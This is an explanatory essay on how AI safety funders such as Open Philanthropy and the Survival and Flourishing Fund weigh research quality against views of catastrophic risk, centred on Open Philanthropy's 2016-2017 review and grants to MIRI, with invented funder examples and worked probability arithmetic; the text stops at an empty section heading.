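# Telling research-quality judgments from risk-level judgments in AI safety grant decisions

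## The question and the funders involved

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including human extinction. Many AI safety organizations are charities that sell nothing and depend on grants from a few philanthropic funders. Applicants and funders often disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Leaders of the most pessimistic organizations publicly say that building advanced AI with present methods will probably lead to catastrophe.

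Some pessimistic organizations have lost the support of the field's largest funder, and others never had it. Observers have inferred from this that funders punish alarm. A grant to a pessimistic organization can likewise be taken as evidence that funders reward alarm and that frightening estimates help with fundraising. Both inferences leave out the funder's reasoning. A funder that declined to support an organization may have found its research weak, or sound but irrelevant. If the organization kept its results private, the funder may have had little to assess.

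The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded it from 2016 to 2020 and apparently not afterwards. In early 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most Open Philanthropy grants, gave MIRI $10 million, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The gap after 2020 could look like a penalty for pessimism and the 2026 gift like a reward for it, but MIRI's leaders were pessimists in both periods.

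### Who recommends and who pays

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, is the largest AI safety grantmaker. Its staff find and investigate projects and recommend grants. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving as separate organizations in a long partnership, through which Tuna and Moskovitz have given over $4 billion across all causes. Other donors gave more than $100 million in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025.

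Good Ventures relies heavily on its adviser, Open Philanthropy. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a notice of a conversation with Tuna. Good Ventures' *How do we decide what to fund?* reports that in 2023 it paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and about $4 million in other areas that interested the foundation itself. It accepts no unsolicited requests, so an applicant seeking its money has to persuade Open Philanthropy's staff, and the grant can still fail if the donor declines to pay. Moskovitz can also give outside this channel. MIRI credits the 2026 gift to him by name and mentions neither organization.

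*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and organizations into the field). The funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone. Some commitments cover several years, such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. The growth in funding matters when interpreting a refusal, because an organization that fell just below the bar in 2024 might clear it in a year with about six times the money, without any change in its research or in anyone's opinion of its alarm about AI risk. Coefficient Giving still expects to refuse many proposals, including good ones.

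The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much smaller and decides differently. It organizes grant rounds for donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In each round, a panel of temporary evaluators, called recommenders, assesses applications using what the fund calls the S-Process. For every applicant, each recommender enters a curve estimating how much good the next dollar would do, given the dollars already assigned. Tallinn enters curves showing how far he wants to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money and proposes grant amounts, which Tallinn can adjust. The fund says this design favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

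The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $2 million in its first round, at the end of 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts the 2025 total at $34.33 million, well above the $10–20 million the fund had forecast. In *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, one analyst sorted the 89 recipients by cause, based on their websites, and attributed about $29 million of the total to AI. For 2026 the fund estimates $20–40 million over all its rounds, including $6–12 million for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

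SFF's recommenders change with every round, and the fund warns applicants that new recommenders may see an old proposal differently. Two of the twelve in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. A pessimistic organization that applies to such a panel faces some judges who share its view of the danger, but may face quite different judges a year later. Any general statement about how the fund views alarm therefore averages over a changing set of people.

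The Long-Term Future Fund pooled gifts from many donors and specialized in small grants to individuals and new projects. It made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor. That averages roughly $43,000 a grant and somewhat under $4 million a year. The yearly average is about one percent of Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure.

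In August 2026 the managers of the LTFF announced that they would close it. They explain in *Closing the LTFF* that the fund's record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people, so a new team should not inherit the name. The successor starts with a seed grant of about $1 million. Most of the remaining balance goes through Lightcone Commons, a new pooled round that uses the S-Process and is expected to disburse $15–25 million the first time. Its donors include Tallinn and Moskovitz. The funders in this field share donors, methods and sometimes evaluators, so refusals from two of them are not fully independent opinions.

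### Quality, relevance and the level of risk

A research-quality judgment is a funder's view of how sound, original and productive an organization's work is. Someone who thinks AI is harmless could still make this judgment by checking the proofs, rerunning the experiments and comparing what the group has produced with the funding it received.

A relevance judgment is a funder's view of how much a line of research would reduce risk if it succeeded. It depends on how the funder expects AI to develop, so flawless work can score close to zero on relevance if it addresses a danger the funder does not expect to arise.

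A risk-level judgment is a view of how likely AI is to cause catastrophe. In a grant decision, the term also covers the funder's reaction to the applicant's estimate, whether admiration, irritation or indifference.

Suppose the hypothetical Northlight Group, a team of five mathematicians, is trying to prove that an AI system able to rewrite its own code will keep its original goals. Its director tells newspapers that the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent. Four funders read the group's application and score its quality and relevance from 0 to 10. Each funds only applications that score at least 6 on both.

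| Funder | Research quality | Relevance | Reaction to the 90 percent estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | None | Refuses |
| B | 8 | 8 | None | Pays |
| C | 8 | 8 | Thinks the director reckless and overrides the scores | Refuses |
| D | 4 | 5 | Thinks the director brave and overrides the scores | Pays |

Funder A expects dangerous AI to develop gradually from today's language models, so it sees no use for the proofs. Funder B expects systems that redesign themselves, so it considers the same proofs vital. Neither gives weight to the director's estimate. Only Funder C penalizes alarm about AI risk, and Funder D is the only one to reward it.

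Changing only the director's estimate would distinguish these funders. If the director had said 10 percent instead of 90, A would still refuse and B would still pay, but C would now pay and D would refuse. Outsiders can't run this test on a real decision, so they can't tell A from C or B from D. Real funders also don't always keep judgments of quality and risk separate. One who finds 90 percent absurd may start to distrust the proofs too, and give the research a lower quality score.

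### What a public grant record contains and omits

Most of the evidence available to outsiders comes from funders' grant databases. A typical entry gives the recipient, the amount, the date and a few words of purpose. Open Philanthropy's page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (MIRI), for example, lists a general-support grant of $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in February 2019. It gives the focus area as "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and lists a committee as the grant's investigator. According to a note, the committee's members reviewed the page but did not write it, and MIRI's staff also reviewed it before publication.

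According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the communications team normally drafts the text, including the account of why the funder made the grant. The investigator approves it and may send it to the grantee for suggestions. The published explanation is a stated rationale, meaning the reason a funder chooses to give, and everyone who handled the text had an incentive to keep it friendly. It is unlikely to include the fact that the grant was nearly rejected, or that someone on the staff thought the applicant's leader was alarmist.

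Even these short explanations have become scarcer. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving published summary pages for most grants from 2012 to mid-2025, and its databases have since listed grants without them. Its *Public Frequently Asked Questions* for grantees still says that the website will outline the rationale for each grant by default, which fits poorly with the more specific publishing policy. The Long-Term Future Fund made a similar change earlier. Its managers used to publish reports explaining their reasoning, until EA Funds, which hosted the fund, replaced the reports with a database listing each grant's fund, grantee, amount and project summary. *EA Funds has a public grants database* says the reports were excellent but took too much of the managers' time. The successor fund plans to publish selected write-ups again every quarter.

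SFF's table gives more detail than most. The 2025 panel was divided into a main track, a fairness track and a freedom track, and the table shows how much each one recommended. MIRI's row shows $1,607,000, of which the freedom track recommended $1,561,000 and the main track, which included MIRI's own two leaders, recommended $46,000. The purpose is listed as "general support", so the table shows which part of the panel wanted to fund MIRI but not why. Stars mark recipients that a recommender wanted to publicly distance themselves from, which is the closest thing to a published objection in any of these records. Only two rows have stars, and both are for applicants who received money.

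The databases omit refusals, so readers cannot use them to calculate a success rate. In the invented case, they would show the grants from B and D but not A or C. Suppose a database lists 3 grants to pessimistic organizations and 30 to others. If 4 pessimistic organizations and 100 others had applied, the funder accepted 75 percent of the pessimists and 30 percent of the rest, which looks like a reward for pessimism. The list would be the same if 30 pessimistic organizations and 100 others had applied, but then the funder accepted only 10 percent of the pessimists, which looks like a penalty.

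Some organizations never apply, because they expect a refusal, dislike the conditions or have money from elsewhere. Funders also limit which applicants they consider. Good Ventures takes no requests, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guarantees evaluation only to applicants who first obtain a small advance called a Speculation Grant. SFF reports that over 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one, but that figure doesn't show how many applications went unevaluated for lack of one. Funders publish little about work they didn't fund. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) is a partial exception, since it lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn funded so that other donors can take them up. The list contains only favorable judgments, so it doesn't show which applicants the panel disliked.

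Public records also omit some private grants. Open Philanthropy published "almost all" of its grants but withheld some for the grantee's safety or privacy, or because publicity would help the grantee's political opponents. From 2023 it also left most individual recipients' names off its pages and removed some from older ones. Coefficient Giving now describes its databases as covering the "vast majority" of grants, usually within a few months, with some similar grants grouped into one entry. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, sends its private funds' reports only to donors, partly so that those funds can support confidential projects, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. A missing entry may therefore mean that the funder refused a grant, that nobody applied, or that a grant was unannounced or not yet posted. The gap matters most for organizations that work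 in secret or on contentious politics, including some pessimistic ones.

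## A funder's written review: Open Philanthropy on MIRI in 2016 and 2017

In September 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and published a much fuller account of the decision than a normal grant entry. It explained that it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess, and that it expected donors to want a frank assessment. In the account, Open Philanthropy gave its views on the quality and relevance of MIRI's research and on MIRI's pessimism, and explained how these views led to the grant amount.

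At the time, MIRI spent about $2 million a year. Its main research program, Agent Foundations, used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI hoped this would help people understand how advanced AI systems reason, and so make them safe. In May 2016 it had announced a second program closer to present-day machine learning, but that program had produced too little for Open Philanthropy to review.

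### How the review worked

MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that leaned toward newer staff, because it wanted to know whether one more hire would contribute anything valuable and to avoid older work that might include collaborations with Paul Christiano, one of its advisors. The sample was therefore better suited to deciding about expansion than to judging all of MIRI's work.

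It also differed slightly from the list MIRI's executive director had in mind. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, reproduced an email he had sent before the review. His list counted two of the five papers as a single result and included a game theory paper that Open Philanthropy did not send out. He gave that paper at least a 40 percent chance of a good verdict from outside reviewers, a higher chance than he gave any of the papers they received.

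Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check. One reviewer gave the example of the digit of pi at position 10^100. Nobody knows that digit, so a sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten, but standard probability theory allows only zero or one because the definition of pi already determines the answer. The remaining paper concerned reflective reasoning, how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. A program that must check a new version of itself before installing it faces this problem, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what such a program can prove.

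Open Philanthropy recruited two groups of reviewers. The outside group had seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all anonymous. The inside group had four technical advisors: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisors read each of the four papers. Three of the papers also had two outside reviewers each, but the paper on reflective reasoning had only one because few people had the background to judge it.

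MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, a method called logical induction, and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. No outside reviewer saw it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's program officer for AI risk, heard it in person and wrote reviews.

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the two groups different questions. According to the email that Soares reproduced, Beckstead asked the outside reviewers about research quality, including whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they added to the theory of reasoning. He explicitly excluded the results' significance for AI risk. He asked the advisors how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda, and how much additional results of this kind would help with AI risk.

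Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, particularly its relevance, and talked many times with MIRI's staff. Finally, Beckstead, Dewey, executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research.

The advisors had a professional stake in the subject. In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) gave their affiliations: Olah worked at Google Brain, Amodei at OpenAI, Christiano at UC Berkeley and Steinhardt at Stanford. Google Brain and OpenAI were developing the machine-learning systems that Agent Foundations largely bypassed. All four advisors had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a rival set of research problems, and Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding work related to it. Christiano had also written a 2015 paper with two MIRI researchers, and he was the most optimistic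 of the four about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply because he had thought about it longest. His collaboration could also explain his optimism, and the published record doesn't settle which explanation is right.

### Relevance and progress

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant the agenda was to reducing risk and how much progress MIRI had made on it.

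The advisors generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. Some thought that solutions would help but would be hard to reach. The advisors strongly agreed that Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative" and noted that some advisors saw significant value in versions of the research, if pursued effectively.

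Both groups found the research progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisors compared the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and added that a supervised student would be substantially more productive. Open Philanthropy made an exception for the paper on reflective reasoning by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, and reported very mixed reviews of an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy.

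Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains every outside review of the three finished papers and the reviews by the three advisors who agreed to publication.

| Paper | Outside reviewers on quality | Advisors on promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | A new capability; about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately | One: about as promising as other proposals. Another: less promising than usual |
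| *Inductive Coherence* | One: theorems seem correct, results not particularly interesting. Another: not extremely impressed | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | One: gaps in the main proof; an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks. Another: a competent graduate student could do so in a day or two | Either "less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

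The reviews of the first paper show that a reviewer can rate a paper's research quality highly and its relevance low. The outside reviewer called it exceptionally well written and an important milestone, but pointed out that the authors had not yet tried the method on a real piece of self-updating software. One advisor thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work he or she knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research" because the problem it addressed seemed unlikely to arise. That advisor's view resembles that of Funder A in the invented case, who admired the proofs but saw no use for them.

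The advisor who reviewed the third paper separated the two judgments less clearly, giving the paper a low rating for AI safety explicitly because its technical contribution was too small. A funder who saw only that rating would mistake a judgment largely about quality for one about relevance. The advisor still thought it worthwhile for someone to explore MIRI's general approach.

The published reviews don't discuss how likely MIRI thought a catastrophe was. The least flattering general remark came from an outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence*, who found MIRI's researchers smart but lacking in "real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer had looked only casually at two or three of MIRI's other papers and advised readers to take the remark with a huge grain of salt. The remark is a judgment about research taste. It could reflect discomfort with an organization outside mainstream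 academia, but nothing in the review connects it with alarm about AI.

### The dispute over what counts as progress

One donor who gave to MIRI that year, and who shared some of Open Philanthropy's doubts, thought the graduate-student comparison was unfair. The donor believed that much of MIRI's contribution was stating vague problems in technical form, and that the solutions may not be hard after that. The donor also thought that supervision helps researchers in an established field more than those trying to start a new one.

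The objection has some force against reviewers who asked how long a competent student would need to reproduce a theorem, since reproducing a result is easier than seeing that it was worth looking for. But the reviewers also examined how MIRI had framed its problems. The first outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* accepted the theorems but objected to the definitions. The paper proposes properties that a good method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements should have, and the reviewer saw no reason to think they were the right ones for modeling or helping a decision maker with limited computing power. The reviewer also noted that the algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially and that a user who stopped it early could not tell how close its answer was to the final one.

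Before the review, Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a more radical version of the donor's argument in comments that Soares attached to his reply. Yudkowsky argued that current progress in AI safety consists mainly of conceptual clarity. In his example, people begin by joking that it might be dangerous to be the person holding an AI's off switch. They make progress when they recognize the unsolved technical problem of how to build a system that has no reason to interfere with the switch. A solution in idealized mathematics comes next, and a practical one much later. He expected the techniques that eventually work to have such simple cores that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think them obvious. He thought difficult proofs were often a sign that MIRI was still confused.

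If Yudkowsky is right, the outside reviewers' questions about difficulty measured the wrong thing. But his argument gives a funder little help in judging results, because one that looks obvious may be a deep simplification or may just be obvious. Soares conceded part of this problem. He wrote that choosing which problems to pursue depends on mathematical intuitions that are hard to pass on, and he hoped that judging them would become easier as MIRI built up a record of solving problems or failing to.

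### MIRI's prediction and reply

Beckstead had asked MIRI to predict the outside reviewers' verdicts before it saw them. Soares gave *Inductive Coherence* a 20 percent chance of a good verdict, a 60 percent chance of an indifferent one and a 20 percent chance of a bad one. He gave the paper on unbounded delays 8, 57 and 35 percent, and the paper on reflective reasoning 10, 65 and 25 percent.

He was broadly right about the first two but underestimated the third, which received the warmest review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer reported important gaps in the proof of the main theorem on unbounded delays but suspected that the authors could repair them. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

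Open Philanthropy's account included a stronger claim from MIRI's predictions. MIRI had said that reviewers were relatively unlikely to be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, unimpressed reviewers are weak evidence that MIRI had not made substantial progress.

Suppose a funder initially thinks it 50 percent likely that MIRI has made substantial progress. Suppose also that reviewers would be unimpressed 80 percent of the time if it had, and 95 percent of the time if it hadn't. After a set of unimpressed reviews, Bayes' rule gives 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.475), so the funder's estimate falls only to about 46 percent. If reviewers would be unimpressed by real progress only 30 percent of the time, with the 95 percent figure unchanged, the estimate falls to 24 percent. These figures are invented,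 but they show that unimpressed reviews should lower the estimate more if qualified outsiders can easily recognize good work of this kind. MIRI had an interest in saying that outsiders couldn't, although it deserves some credit for saying so in advance.

Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers. Dewey's 100 hours of work partly address the complaint that reviewers lacked time, but the funder still wasn't confident afterward that it fully understood MIRI's research.

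MIRI described the reviews as generally negative and the criticisms as reasonable, meaning that it either agreed with them or thought the disagreement would take a longer conversation to resolve. It disagreed with the reviewers about the significance of the two weakest papers. One showed how to assign probabilities that respect logical relations between statements, for example by never giving two incompatible claims a total above 1. The other showed how to learn from observed patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in pi. The simplest methods for these two tasks conflict, and MIRI said that trying to reconcile them led to logical induction, the unpublished fifth result. MIRI acknowledged that it might have explained the papers poorly, or that their importance might be hard to see from the papers alone.

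Soares expected two differences to explain most of the gap between MIRI's research priorities and the advisors'. Both sides expected that people would not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason, but Soares thought it much harder than the advisors did to make such systems safe without that understanding. He also thought it easier than they did for basic research to change which kind of AI came first. On his account, MIRI's pessimism was one reason it had chosen the research that the advisors thought irrelevant.

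### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Soares had told the funder that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant primarily because of its strong reservations about the Agent Foundations research. This is the funder's own account of its reasons, but it fits the long review that preceded it. The rationale combines the judgment that progress had been limited with the judgment that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk.

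The funder then had to decide whether to give anything. It gave several reasons for doing so, of quite different kinds.

One reason for the grant was that Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own assessment. MIRI had worked on the problem for many years when few others did, and few people were clearly qualified to judge its work. If the research was better than it looked, support would be especially valuable, because traditional funders were unlikely to provide it. Open Philanthropy also believed that funding MIRI would bring more technical people into the field without drawing many away from more useful work.

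Other reasons for the grant concerned MIRI's past. As early as 2001, MIRI had written publicly and in depth about the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving AI systems the goals people intend. The advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it should receive some support for this work. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organizations that the funder considered useful. Part of the money was in recognition of the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review, which was several times what nonprofits usually spend.

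Open Philanthropy included MIRI's pessimism among its reasons in favor of a grant. It observed that MIRI seemed to assign "an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents" and to be pessimistic about how hard it would be to make safety measures robust and general. It valued this kind of intellectual diversity and thought the field probably benefited from having some people concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong. It thought MIRI might be especially suited to this.

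This favors a high estimate of risk, but it isn't the same as agreeing with the estimate or rewarding alarm as such. Because a diversity argument depends on the view being rare, the same funder could support one group that expects catastrophe and see much less reason to support a fifth.

Open Philanthropy's list of risks and reservations included MIRI's way of communicating, which it considered often idiosyncratic and undiplomatic. It believed that MIRI had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on AI safety for fear of being associated with MIRI. It also mentioned unprofessional behavior by MIRI's staff that carried similar risks. It worried about MIRI's limited contact with academia and lack of hands-on experience in machine learning, because it suspected that safety research works best when closely tied to cutting-edge machine learning.

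The complaint about communication comes closer than anything else in the account to penalizing MIRI for its alarm about AI risk. Open Philanthropy objected to MIRI's manner and its effect on other researchers, not to its estimate of the risk. An organization can state a high probability of catastrophe politely, but manner and estimate are hard to separate in practice, because researchers who find a warning absurd may also find it undiplomatic. Open Philanthropy gave no examples that would let a reader check whether researchers were reacting to MIRI's manner or to its estimate.

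Open Philanthropy did not calculate the final amount from these reasons, but chose the figure it said would most accurately signal its attitude. It wrote that one could make a case for any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year. It compared $500,000 a year with what it expected to give higher-end, though not the highest-end, academic grantees in the field. It added that it did not consider MIRI's research alone equal in value to theirs, since MIRI's other contributions made up part of the total.

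The research judgments therefore best explain why the grant was not three times larger. On those judgments alone, Open Philanthropy could easily have refused to fund MIRI at all. It made the grant for other reasons, including MIRI's pessimism, though it did not say how much weight it gave this.

Open Philanthropy also set out in advance what would affect future funding. It saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after one year, because it thought most of its open questions would take longer to answer and steady support would help MIRI plan. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years, when renewal would probably require a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of Agent Foundations, impressive results from the machine-learning program, or another kind of new positive impact. None of these conditions required MIRI to lower its estimate of the danger or communicate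 differently.

### The 2017 renewal

In October 2017, about a year after the original grant, Open Philanthropy recommended a renewal of $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) called it by far the largest contribution the institute had ever received. At $1.25 million a year, the renewal was two and a half times the 2016 rate and close to the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had declined to give. Its total exceeded the $3 million that the rejected option would have provided over two years. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It usually prefers not to go beyond half, partly to protect the independence of the organizations it supports.

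Open Philanthropy attributed the change largely to two developments. The main one was a very positive review of the work on logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who cared about AI safety. At least one of the funder's close advisors considered the reviewer outstanding, as did the machine-learning community generally. In 2016 the funder had found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

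Outside reviewers had not assessed logical induction in 2016, though MIRI already considered it more impressive than its older work. The funder had reserved judgment until it could read a written version, so at least part of the difference between the two grants came from when MIRI wrote up the result. If MIRI had finished the paper a few months earlier, the 2016 reviews might have been less negative, even though MIRI's abilities and its estimate of the danger would have been the same.

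Even after the review, the funder remained skeptical of the value of MIRI's research, based on the balance of its advisors' opinions and arguments. It said that it would not generally make a comparable grant to any lab on the strength of one such review. But it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other safety work.

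That reasoning makes sense if the funder cares more about a small chance of a very large benefit than about the average opinion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful agenda is worth 100 units and a failed one is worth nothing. If one credible enthusiast raises the chance of success from 2 to 6 percent, the expected value triples from 2 to 6 units, although the funder still considers failure 94 percent likely. But a funder who consults enough experts will eventually find an enthusiast for almost anything. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer or reproduce the review on the grant page, and it did not report how many other people it had asked since 2016. Readers also can't tell whether the reviewer praised the mathematics or believed that it would reduce risk.

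The other development was that Open Philanthropy had made several more AI safety grants by late 2017. In 2016 it had made few, and it feared that a large one to MIRI would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. After the additional grants, the same amount would stand out less. MIRI's grant therefore grew partly because Open Philanthropy had funded other organizations, a reason unrelated to the quality or relevance of MIRI's research or to MIRI's alarm about AI.

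Open Philanthropy's written reasons make it unlikely that MIRI's pessimism caused its annual support to rise by 150 percent in about a year, though a reader who had only the grant database might conclude that it did. Open Philanthropy had already noted MIRI's high estimate of the risk in 2016 and reported no change in it a year later. It again listed MIRI's distinctive perspectives as part of the original case for support, but a factor that stays the same is a poor explanation for an increase. Open Philanthropy published much less about later grants. In 2019 it said that it saw the pros and cons much as before and let a committee's combined judgments set the amount, and in 2020 it recommended a further $7,703,750.

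### How far to trust the funder's account

Open Philanthropy wrote the explanations of both grants itself. The 2016 page presents mainly the opinions of Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy had the usual incentive to keep it friendly, and MIRI's staff read it before publication. Even so, the page criticizes MIRI for undiplomatic communication, unprofessional behavior by some staff and unimpressive research. The inclusion of these criticisms gives some reason to believe that the stated reservations were the real ones.

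The account is also incomplete where it matters most. Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that it was publishing only high-level conclusions about Agent Foundations and would add the detailed reasoning later. The published reviews cover three of the five results and omit one of the four advisors. They contain individual opinions from before the day-long meeting, plus one reviewer's later addition, but don't show how the group combined those opinions.

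Even a complete record would not show how much MIRI's pessimism affected the grant. That would require knowing what Open Philanthropy would have paid for the same five results from an organization that thought catastrophe unlikely. Judging by the written reasons, Open Philanthropy would not have credited that organization for intellectual diversity and might not have complained about its communication. But if Soares was right about where the disagreement lay, a less pessimistic MIRI would probably have chosen different problems and given the reviewers different papers.

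## How a view of the risk enters a view of the research

If Soares was right, MIRI's beliefs about AI influenced which problems it chose to study. A funder's beliefs about AI can likewise influence how it judges that research. Research quality and the danger of AI are separate questions, but a funder's view of the danger shapes its forecast of which research will matter. It can also lead the funder to treat an applicant's estimate of the danger as a sign of good or poor judgment. Reviewers also tend to give higher marks to research whose findings they already believe.

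### Four disagreements about risk

A funder who rejects an applicant's view of the risk may disagree about how likely the harm is, how confident the applicant should be in that estimate, how hard it is to make AI safe, or what policy should follow, such as a halt to AI development. A funder can disagree on one of these points and agree on the others.

Yudkowsky's message is that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, everyone dies. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, wrote in a personal comment that since 2010 his own inside view, the conclusion he reaches from the arguments themselves, has been that if anyone builds it under roughly current conditions, "probably everyone dies (or is severely disempowered)". He thinks he and Yudkowsky differ mainly over how confident anyone can reasonably be about poorly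 understood technologies that will arrive in poorly understood circumstances. Muehlhauser's all-things-considered view, which also takes account of comparable cases and defers partly to other people who have studied the question, is more agnostic and has not consistently stayed above "probably".

Suppose two people each conclude from the arguments that catastrophe is 70 percent likely, and each knows that other informed people put the figure at 20 percent on average. The first gives the two figures equal weight and ends at 45 percent. The second gives nine-tenths of the weight to their own figure and ends at 65 percent. Only the second would say that catastrophe is probable, although both read the arguments the same way.

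Muehlhauser wrote his comment partly to answer the suggestion that people in his circle soften their warnings to stay respectable. He was describing his own beliefs and said he was not speaking for Open Philanthropy, his employer. The comment is still good evidence that not everyone who turns down a pessimistic organization thinks the danger is small. A grantmaker with his views might find an applicant overconfident while agreeing with most of its reasons for worry.

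People can also agree on the level of risk but disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. Two people might both put the risk at 50 percent, one because they think nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, the other because they expect companies in a hurry to skip precautions that would have worked. The first has a reason to fund basic research, and the second to fund regulation.

Policy conclusions also depend on more than the probability. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent may want a halt because they find that intolerable, while someone who puts it at 90 percent may oppose a halt because they think it can't be enforced. Muehlhauser wants people who share Yudkowsky's view to argue for it loudly, and he considers lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he thinks public argument can achieve only so much while the evidence is unclear. He credits most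 concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and AI companies' safety policies, to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly out of public view. A funder who agrees with him could share a campaign group's alarm and still prefer to pay for quieter work.

### Relevance depends on the expected future

The difficulty of making AI safe matters most when a funder judges the relevance of technical research. Suppose that either engineers can make systems built with present methods safe by finding and fixing their faults, or nobody can make them safe without a new theory of how they reason. Northlight, the invented group of mathematicians, is trying to supply that theory. If it succeeds, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 40 percent if the theory is needed, but by only one percentage point, usually from 10 to 9 percent, if engineers can fix the faults without it.

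Four more invented funders agree that Northlight's mathematics is good. They differ in what they expect from AI.

| Funder | Chance that present methods are unfixable | Overall risk without the theory | Chance that the theory arrives in time | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10% | 17% | 5% | 0.25 points |
| F | 80% | 66% | 5% | 1.6 points |
| G | 10% | 66% | 5% | 0.25 points |
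| H | 80% | 66% | 0.5% | 0.16 points |

For Funder E, the expected reduction is 0.05 × (0.10 × 40 + 0.90 × 1), or about 0.25 points. For Funder F, it is 1.6 points, more than six times as much, because F puts an 80 percent chance on the condition where the theory matters. If both funders require a reduction of one point from a grant of this size, only F makes the grant, even though neither has judged the mathematicians by how worried they are.

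Funder G is as alarmed as F but values the research no more than E does. G thinks present methods are probably fixable but companies won't bother to apply the fixes, so G puts the risk in the fixable case at 64 percent rather than 10. Funder H agrees with F about the danger and the difficulty but expects advanced AI so soon that a theory would almost certainly come too late, so H is the least interested of the four. Open Philanthropy's advisors reasoned similarly about Agent Foundations in 2016.

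The example supports the claim that relevance depends on a forecast, but not the simpler claim that alarmed funders favor alarmed applicants. A more alarmed funder may value a research agenda more or less, depending on the reason for the alarm.

A funder can weaken this dependence by spreading its money across several forecasts. Funder E might set aside a tenth of its budget for the 10 percent chance that present methods are unfixable, and Northlight would then compete only with other groups preparing for that case. The forecast would still determine the size of that share. Organizations that concentrate on theory because they think present methods are unfixable would still do badly with funders like E, even if no one there held their pessimism against them.

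### The estimate as evidence of competence

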